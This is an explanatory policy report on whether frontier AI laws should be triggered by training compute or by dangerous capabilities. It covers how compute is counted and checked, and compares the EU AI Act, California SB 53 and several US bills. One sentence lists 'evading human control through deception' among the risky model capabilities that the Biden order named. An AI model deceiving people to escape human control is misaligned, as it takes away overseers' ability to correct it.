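# Measurability and the legal triggers for frontier AI obligations: training compute or dangerous capabilities

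## What a legal trigger is and why it has to be measurable

Frontier AI regulation places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, often called frontier models. Typical duties are to tell the authorities about a large training run, test the model for dangerous abilities and guard it against theft. In the United States, President Biden imposed such duties in an October 2023 executive order, which the government has since rescinded. The European Union adopted more demanding ones in its AI Act of 2024. Every law of this kind needs a test for which models it covers. Most lawmakers have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while building a model. Yet the harms they have in mind, such as an attack with a biological weapon, depend on what the finished model can do, and training compute is only indirect evidence of that.

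Bramling, a hypothetical company with forty employees, has rented 5,000 processors for ten weeks to train a general-purpose language model. Before the run starts, its lawyer has to find out whether a frontier AI law applies to the company and, if so, what the law requires.

A *legal trigger* is a condition that, once met, makes an obligation apply to a developer or a model. A *scope trigger* determines who the law covers, and a *duty trigger* determines which measures someone already covered must take. In traffic law, driving on a public road is a scope trigger, and snow on a mountain pass is a duty trigger if it obliges drivers to fit chains. A legislature can also use one condition for both purposes, so that a model that meets it takes on every duty at once.

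Many triggers in ordinary regulation are numbers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity with a set value, and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer attention from the Federal Reserve. For AI, the report lists four kinds of quantity that a law could use: properties of the developer (such as headcount), the money or compute used to build the model, properties of the model itself (such as test results) and its impact (such as the number of users). A law that counted staff might not cover Bramling, which has forty employees. The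 report advises against counting staff because small companies can build hugely influential and potentially risky models, and it cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

### Rules, standards and proxies

Bramling's lawyer would prefer a rule to a standard. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes a rule as attaching a fixed legal result to one or more "triggering facts", and gives the example of a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit. A driver doing 70 has broken it, whatever the road conditions. A standard, such as "drive safely", states an aim and leaves someone to judge later whether the driver met it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards.

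Kaplow also compares rules and standards by who has to work out the right answer. The lawmaker works it out once when writing a rule, whereas a standard leaves everyone subject to the law to work it out again. A rule therefore saves the most effort when many people face the same question, as drivers on a motorway do. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so this saving is modest here, and the case for a rule depends more on certainty and ease of checking.

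The Biden order, Executive Order 14110, contained one definition of each type. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, compares them in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The first definition covered broadly trained models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as helping with chemical or biological weapons. The second, a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a better one, covered general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Two honest experts could disagree about whether Bramling's model met the first definition, but Bramling could check the second with simple arithmetic.

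The number in the second definition is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that lawmakers use in place of the thing they care about. Proxies are common in law, and the usual example is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule against vehicles in a park. The rule is meant to protect some mixture of safety, quiet and clean air. The same institute's article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses Hart's park to explain the two ways a proxy can fail to match its purpose. If the rule's only purpose were to spare visitors diesel fumes, it would be *over-inclusive*, because it would also keep out electric cars, which emit none. If its purpose were to stop loud music, it would be *under-inclusive*, because anybody could still carry in a portable speaker.

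Neither fault alone is reason to reject a rule. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer, whom the article follows here, compares "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". Some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous, but the number is so much easier to obey and enforce that it is often worth the errors. This argument depends on the errors staying small, and with fast-moving technology they can grow quickly. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the threshold from 195 in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 85,000 by the end of 2000, because ordinary commercial machines kept overtaking it. By then buyers could also link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. The metric had failed as a proxy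 for dangerous computing power through hardware progress alone, without anyone needing to cheat, but the government kept it until 2006.

Companies also design products to stay just within a known legal limit. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its leading chips to comply and sold the new versions there until the department extended the restrictions to them a year later. A clear limit helps honest companies plan, but it also shows companies that want to avoid the rule how far they can go. A vaguer standard would have made Nvidia's redesign riskier.

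### Fair notice and the ability to check

A trigger has to be measurable for two legal reasons, one concerning the regulated company and the other the state. The first is *fair notice*, which means that a person must be able to know beforehand whether the law applies and what it demands. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle in FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2012). The Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, had fined 45 ABC-affiliated stations $27,500 each over an episode that showed momentary nudity. The Court held that the Commission had not told broadcasters in advance that momentary nudity or a fleeting expletive could count as indecent, and that its standards were therefore vague as applied to the broadcasts in the case.

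That case concerned forbidden conduct rather than coverage, but the same reasoning applies to a scope trigger, because Bramling cannot know what the law requires of it unless it knows whether the law covers it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the harm of leaving this unclear. Some companies comply out of caution with rules that do not bind them, while others unintentionally fall short and are punished. The public is also harmed, through weaker protection and more litigation over who is covered.

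The second reason is *administrability*, meaning that a regulator must be able to check the answer. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York, which suggests that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them, because many will conclude that it does not. They add that without an agreed method, regulators and companies can stall over how to measure a quantity even when everyone accepts that it matters. A trigger can give a company fair notice without being administrable. For example, Bramling might know from its own secret tests that its model is dangerous, while the regulator has no evidence of it.

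Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, rate compute highly on ease of checking, because the company that rents out the processors can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data, while testing capabilities may require access to sensitive details. Bommasani and colleagues are less sure that compute has the advantage, because outsiders may be able to repeat a test on a model, while confirming its compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. Each view is right for a different kind of checker. A cloud provider can check compute during training, before outside testers have a model to examine. Once a model is publicly available, a university group could test it but could not tell from the model how many operations went into training it.

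### From compute to capability to risk

Bramling's lawyer will meet three words that people in this debate sometimes use as if they were interchangeable. *Training compute* is the total number of operations that the applicable law counts towards building a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. It is easy to confuse the total with a processor's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed it gets through about 1.9 × 10^20. If Bramling's 5,000 processors are A100s, ten weeks of work comes to at most 9.4 × 10^24 operations, a little short of the 10^25 at which the EU's strictest duties for such models presumptively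 begin. (How the law counts those operations is more complicated than this sum.)

A *capability* is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software. A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines *risk* as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

Training compute is linked to risk through loss and capability. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and this relationship is regular enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability. Risk depends partly on capability, and also on who has access to the model and what safeguards surround it. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Larger models have at times done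 worse on some tasks, and abilities can appear to jump while loss falls smoothly.

The last link, from capability to risk, is the loosest, because much of the risk depends on things outside the model. Suppose Bramling trains two identical models, lets its own chemists use one under supervision and puts the other on the internet for anyone to download. The two have the same capabilities but pose very different risks. Koessler and colleagues list other factors outside the model, including how many malicious people want to use it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. The first definition in Executive Order 14110 covered a capable model even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users reaching the dangerous abilities, so it deliberately left out part of what determines risk.

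The law could instead be written in terms of risk, as it is in other industries. Under US aviation rules, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider this approach ideal in principle, but judge estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to base such decisions on. They recommend that companies use limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more reversible the duties based on it should be. They think compute should be a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention and that capability tests should then decide most of the safeguards, which makes compute a tolerable scope trigger but a poor duty trigger.

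Some critics would base regulation on how AI is used rather than on the model or how it was made. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, object that several prominent laws and bills treat compute as a proxy for risk, although small models in sensitive settings can also cause harm. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend that regulation target uses and their effects, and rely on technical proxies only sparingly. This is persuasive for a hiring tool that discriminates, and Heim and Koessler agree that compute should not govern such cases. It is weaker for the harms that frontier laws mainly address. If a regulator examines a model that could help with a biological weapon only after someone has used it, that use may be an attack. For those harms, some trigger based on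 the model or how it was made seems hard to avoid.

### Three moments at which the question arises

Whether a trigger can be measured also depends on when the measurement is made. Before training, Bramling can estimate its compute from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and it has a financial reason to be careful because processors are expensive. It can't yet test the model's capabilities, and any forecast of them would be a guess that a regulator could hardly check. Some duties nevertheless make sense only if they apply from this point. Heim and Koessler mention protecting the model from theft during the training run. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a law can hardly require a company to follow certain practices for its training data if the company learns only after deployment that it was covered.

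A trigger based on measured capability can first work between training and release, when testers can examine the trained model. That is early enough to require safeguards or hold the model back, but too late to impose obligations during training. Tests at this point may also understate the model's capabilities, because developers can improve a trained model considerably by fine-tuning it further and giving it tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Testers who skip them will measure a weaker model than the one users eventually get.

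Some facts can be measured only after release, such as how many people use the model, what they use it for and what has gone wrong. EU law already relies on user counts elsewhere, giving extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A regulator can use such a count to decide when to demand incident reports or closer monitoring, though these measures cannot undo a release. If Bramling has published its model for anyone to download, it may not know how many users the model has, because other people are running copies on their own machines.

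## How training compute is counted

The 9.4 × 10^24 operations that Bramling's lawyer calculated for ten weeks on 5,000 A100s is a maximum. No training run keeps its processors at top speed, because each chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. To state the real total, Bramling has to estimate how close to top speed its chips run and decide which of its computing counts toward the model. Developers use two methods for the estimate, and the AI Act's enforcer accepts either under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

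### Two ways to reach a total

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L the length of the run in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieve on average. Suppose a large developer runs 25,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds, so the total is

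25,000 × (7.78 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25.

That is almost seven times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about two-thirds of the 10^26 threshold in both the Biden order and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. At 50%, the value the Commission assumes in its sample calculations, the same run comes to 9.7 × 10^25, and a little above 51% it crosses the US threshold. At 35% utilisation, Bramling's run comes to 3.3 × 10^24, only a third of the EU threshold.

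The architecture method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, then backward to work out how to adjust each parameter, one of the numbers that make up the model. In a standard design the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

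C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Tokens count each time the model reads them. One model in the Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion. If Bramling plans a model with 60 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.2 × 10^24, very close to the hardware figure.

The six in the formula depends on counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Chips often perform both in a single step, so an engineer who counted steps would report half as many operations. Under a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under the Biden order (Federal Register, 2024), companies were to count each such step as two operations. The formula also fits only "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many recent models send each token through only part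 of the network, and for those P has to be the number of parameters in use. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, includes complex designs like these among its measurement problems.

The two methods can also give different figures for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which raises the hardware figure but not 6 × P × D. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work. It accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, provided the developer records its assumptions. This tolerance doesn't matter for the 25,000-chip run, whose true figure would lie between 4.8 and 8.8 × 10^25, but it matters for estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 ×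 10^25, because the true figure could then be on either side of the EU threshold.

### Which operations belong to the model

Someone has to decide which computations to count before either formula can be used. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, there was no standard method. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also called for clear standards on how developers measure and report compute.

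The Biden order, in the Federal Register (2023), contained no rules for counting the "integer or floating-point operations" in its threshold, so on nearly all the cases below the order itself has nothing to offer. SB 53 has one sentence on the subject. According to the copy of the statute in a database of AI policy, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The European Commission has gone furthest. Its general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it adds a list of exclusions that it may change as the technology does. (For a much lower line of 10^23, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose at all, it counts only the operations that directly contribute to adjusting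 the parameters.)

Discarded runs are the simplest of the hard cases. Developers run small experiments before the main training run and sometimes abandon a large run partway. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. An abandoned run seems to fall under this exclusion if Bramling then starts again from scratch. If Bramling restarts from the saved parameters, the earlier compute counts, because a developer must include the compute used to train any existing parameters it builds into a model. SB 53 counts from the "original training run" and has no rule on earlier failed attempts.

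Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If the data is private, the Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including samples the developer discarded. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it, even though producing a token takes only a forward pass, about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If the generating model is the same size as the model being trained and the developer keeps one token in ten, each kept token takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate.

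The compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Read literally, this exception would let Bramling lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether generating it is part of a training run.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on smaller, selected data. The EU guidelines and SB 53 both count the compute it uses, and the Commerce Department's proposal included it in the definition of training. But that proposal set its threshold for "any AI model training run" and did not specify whether a company should add its fine-tuning compute to that of the first large run. In the EU, the count can keep rising after release because the Commission treats anything the developer does to a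 model after its main run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. They argue that the scaling laws, which justify using compute at all, describe only pre-training, the first large run. They add that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes it impractical to keep a running total. The argument about size has weakened the most. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that pre-training made up 90–99% of the total when EU lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, but that developers now rely heavily on later stages that can use a great deal of compute. The scaling-law argument still has some force, because an operation in one stage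 is not worth the same as an operation in another.

One of those later stages is reinforcement learning, which SB 53 names explicitly. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a second model (a reward model) scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute for the adjustments counts, and the general rule appears to cover the compute for the attempts too, since the model learns from them. The guidelines leave out the compute for training a reward model, although Epoch AI lists reward models among the methods that can use significant compute.

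In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the teacher's own training toward the student's total, but it does count the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations and training the student took 2 × 10^24, the student's total is 2 × 10^24 plus any operations used to generate that data. SB 53 has no rule on distillation. The exclusion is convenient because the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher's training took, but it can also let a capable model stay below a threshold.

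By contrast, the Commission adds up the training compute of all the models that go into a merged model. Merging, which averages or splices the models' parameters, itself uses almost no compute. Three models of 4 × 10^24 each would make a merged model of 1.2 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines do not specify whether pre-training shared by the original models counts once or several times. The lawyer Zach Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes researchers who linked six openly available models so that each could use the others' answers. Together the six beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark, but the merging rule would not cover them because their parameters stayed separate. SB 53 does not mention merging, though a merger could perhaps be a "material modification".

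Many chips calculate faster when numbers are stored in shorter, less precise formats, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and spends the time saved on more training will therefore report more operations for the same chips and the same number of weeks. Neither SB 53 nor the Biden order adjusts for precision. Both cover integer operations (calculations on whole numbers), whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. A training run in integer arithmetic might thus raise a legal question in Europe that it would not raise in California, although nearly all AI training now uses floating-point numbers.

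A different rule applies when one firm modifies another's model. The Commission regards the modifying firm as responsible for the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original. It chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^24 operations to adapt a model that took 3 × 10^25. That is a sixth of the original compute, so the firm is under the limit. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the EU already classes the model as posing systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. The same work would then put the firm over it. The Commission expects few firms to reach the limit for now.

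SB 53 has no such fraction. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a firm making small changes to someone else's model does not qualify. But its wording on modifications to "a preceding foundation model" leaves some room to argue that the computing power used in the original training run also counts.

### Forecasting the figure before a run

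Both formulas can also be applied to a planned run, and the Commission relies on this. It expects developers to estimate the total before the main run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25. The notice should give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the developer reached it. Developers with lower estimates have to keep tracking the total, including after release. The Commerce Department's proposal in the Federal Register would have required quarterly notices of runs planned for the next six months, so a notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. SB 53 also covers developers who have only started training but intend to pass the threshold.

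Compute forecasts are good for pre-training but less accurate for later stages. The developer decides the number of parameters and tokens before pre-training starts, but it may extend reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving, or generate more synthetic data than planned. As these later stages take a larger share of total compute, estimates made before training become less reliable. The 30% tolerance exists partly for this reason.

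### Who could check a reported figure

Current laws rely mainly on developers to report their training compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US under the Biden order set up an independent way to verify that reported figures were accurate or that companies had declared all their runs. The European Commission asks developers to describe their method, which gives inspectors something to examine, but the underlying records belong to the developer. California's legislature has deferred the issue. SB 53 (AGORA copy) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by January 2027 and every year afterwards, with a preference for definitions that outsiders can verify.

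Cloud providers are currently the outsiders best placed to estimate training compute. Their billing records already include how many chips of which type a customer used and for how long, which are three of the four numbers in the hardware formula. Without the fourth, utilisation, they can calculate only a ceiling. For Bramling that ceiling is 9.4 × 10^24, so by the hardware method a provider can tell from billing records alone that the rented chips could not have taken the model past the EU line. For the run on 25,000 chips the ceiling is 1.9 × 10^26, so the provider cannot tell from these records whether the developer crossed the US line.

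Billing records do not show what the chips were doing, and they miss developers who own their data centres or split the work among several providers. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody was hiding their activity in those tests, and researchers have not systematically tested the method against customers who are. The Biden order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have made cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers.

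The chips could in principle provide the missing number. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but they were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against a developer who wants to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to matter. Electricity use is easier to measure but is a much cruder indicator, because a data centre simulating the climate can look like one training a model. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, proposes that public computing centres start recording known workloads now to learn how to distinguish training from running trained models and from other computing.

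Researchers outside the developer can also use the same formulas to estimate a model's compute. The Commission did this for eight small models. For one, it took the 370,000 chip-hours the developer had published, assumed 50% utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Such an estimate can expose an arithmetical mistake or a claim that does not fit the model's known size. It cannot detect false chip-hours, and it is of little use if the developer publishes nothing. Undeclared runs are harder still to estimate, since there is no figure to start from.

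### One model, several totals

Even with perfect records, the training compute total would depend on the counting rules. Suppose Bramling trains a second, larger model partly on text generated by another company's model, and Bramling's engineers log every operation exactly.

| Computation | Operations (× 10^24) | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 7.0 | counts | counts |
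| Abandoned first attempt, not reused | 2.0 | apparently excluded | no rule |
| Teacher's writing of private training data | 2.0 | counts | no rule |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 | counts | counts |
| Training of the reward model | 0.5 | excluded | no rule |
| Teacher's own training | 30.0 | excluded | no rule |

If only pre-training counts, as Heim and Koessler recommend, the total is 7.0 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The items that SB 53 names add up to 9.0 × 10^24. Under the Commission's rules the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so Bramling has to notify the Commission. Counting everything gives about 4.4 × 10^25, about six times the lowest figure. All of these sums are correct, yet they differ by far more than the 30% that the Commission allows for imprecise measurement.

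Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method matters little, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth, and the leading developers soon pass the range where the method could change the result. Their argument holds for the 25,000-chip run, which is over the EU threshold by any reasonable count. It is less useful for smaller companies close to a threshold, such as Bramling, because the choice of what to include can decide whether the law applies to them. Those companies also cannot treat the Commission's choices as final, since its guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

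## Which laws set a compute threshold and what it switches on

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. The American state laws, the main federal bills and South Korea set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Bramling's second model, at 1.1 × 10^25 by the Commission's count, therefore gives the company duties in Europe but none under the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. The table lists each text's threshold, other countable conditions, the resulting duties and its status in December 2026.

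| Instrument | Compute threshold | Other countable conditions | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None in the interim rule | Report training, security measures and safety-test results to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
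| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | As in California | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports and ownership filings | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | As in California | Close to the RAISE Act, plus independent audits | Enacted |
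| South Korea AI Basic Act (2025) | 10^26, set by decree | None | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the science ministry | In force since January 2026; fines suspended at first |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | 10^26 | None | Take part in federal testing before deployment | Bill, not passed |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $50 million; above $500 million for the heavier duties | Close to SB 53, plus audits by licensed verifiers | Discussion draft |
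| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (2026) | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months, in two tiers | Safety framework and yearly audit; the largest developers also face a licensed assessment | Bill, not passed |

A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold must disclose, test or report. No law in force forbids training or releasing a model because of its compute total alone.

### The executive order that introduced 10^26

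Executive Order 14110 was the first legal use of the figure in the United States. Its reporting duties concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that contain at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they would. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

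In practice, compute thresholds determined which companies had to report. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever it could do. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. Those models are much smaller than leading language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have left them all out. Companies therefore had no duty to report a language model below 10^26 operations, even if it was dangerous.

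A developer above the training-compute threshold had to describe its training activities and its protection against theft, disclose who held the model's parameters, and report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order also covered large computing clusters, with an interim threshold of 10^20 operations per second at theoretical peak. A cluster of that size running at full speed would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

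The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 kept the 10^26 threshold for training runs. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. California lawmakers had already used the figure in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and they used it again in SB 53 a year later.

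### The thresholds now in force

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in the Act's systemic-risk category. Its developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

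SB 53 has two levels. Everyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report with each new model. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, this report includes basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

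A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 thus includes capability thresholds, but each company writes its own, and they don't affect who the law covers. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. Only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a small developer that ignores its reporting duties risks less.

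New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it, applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on compute and set penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. The final version instead follows California's definitions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York and Illinois both require incident reports within 72 hours and regular filings about a large developer's ownership, and both allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires independent audits. The Illinois bill, SB 315, was still awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. By October, American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted it among three enacted state laws.

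South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The decree also sets criteria for how advanced the system's technology is and how serious its risks are, which a developer cannot settle by calculation. These criteria matter a great deal, since officials acknowledged when the law took effect in January 2026 that no model in the world yet met the full test. Developers of any system that meets it must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry.

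### Three bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It has the simplest trigger of the three federal texts and the heaviest consequence. Any developer of a system above 10^26 would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over material such as code, training data and model parameters on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

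In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It copies much of SB 53 but would not count a company as a frontier developer if its revenue the year before was $50 million or less. Large developers, again those with revenue above $500 million, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year and then every six months. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that clause to affect the three state frontier laws most, so enacting the draft could suspend most of the American half of the table.

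Obernolte's later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates from July. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the quantity of computing power in "subsection (l)", which does not exist because the bill numbers its definitions. The drafters probably switched from letters to numbers and did not update the cross-references. L is the twelfth letter, and paragraph (12) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Likewise, the clause on changing the revenue and spending figures points to subsections (o) and (v), the fifteenth and twenty-second letters, and paragraphs (15) and (22) define large and very large developers. A court would very likely apply the 10^26 threshold, but the bill needs correcting.

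Both House texts also have a gap for unfinished training runs. They cover a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but they define a frontier model by the compute used in its training, without mentioning intended compute. A company two weeks into a very large run could therefore argue that no frontier model exists yet. The argument may well fail, since it would make "initiated" almost meaningless, but SB 53 avoids it by covering a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power.

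### What revenue and spending conditions add

Unlike compute, which measures a model, revenue and spending measure a company. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an early version of SB 53 had only the compute threshold, and a committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The legislature later raised the figure to $500 million.

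The FRONTIER Act defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. The totals include affiliates (companies under common control), and a company has to check them on the first day of every month. All large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, and a licensed verifier would also assess the very large ones.

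These conditions can sort the same companies very differently. Suppose three developers have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations:

- A laboratory with no products has spent $3 billion of its investors' money in three years.
- A start-up has had revenue of $10 million, $15 million and $30 million in the last three years, and has spent $1.05 billion on AI over the same period.
- A software company earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI in three years.

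| Developer | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without products | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Start-up | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large |
| Software company | Large | Large | Frontier developer |

The laboratory spends more on AI than the other two put together, but it does not count as large under any of the three texts because each requires revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires both spending and revenue, so a company that spends $3 billion but has sold nothing does not qualify. If the purpose of the tiers is to put the heaviest duties on the companies most able to build dangerous models, spending alone would be the better test. Revenue makes more sense as a rough guide to which companies can afford to comply.

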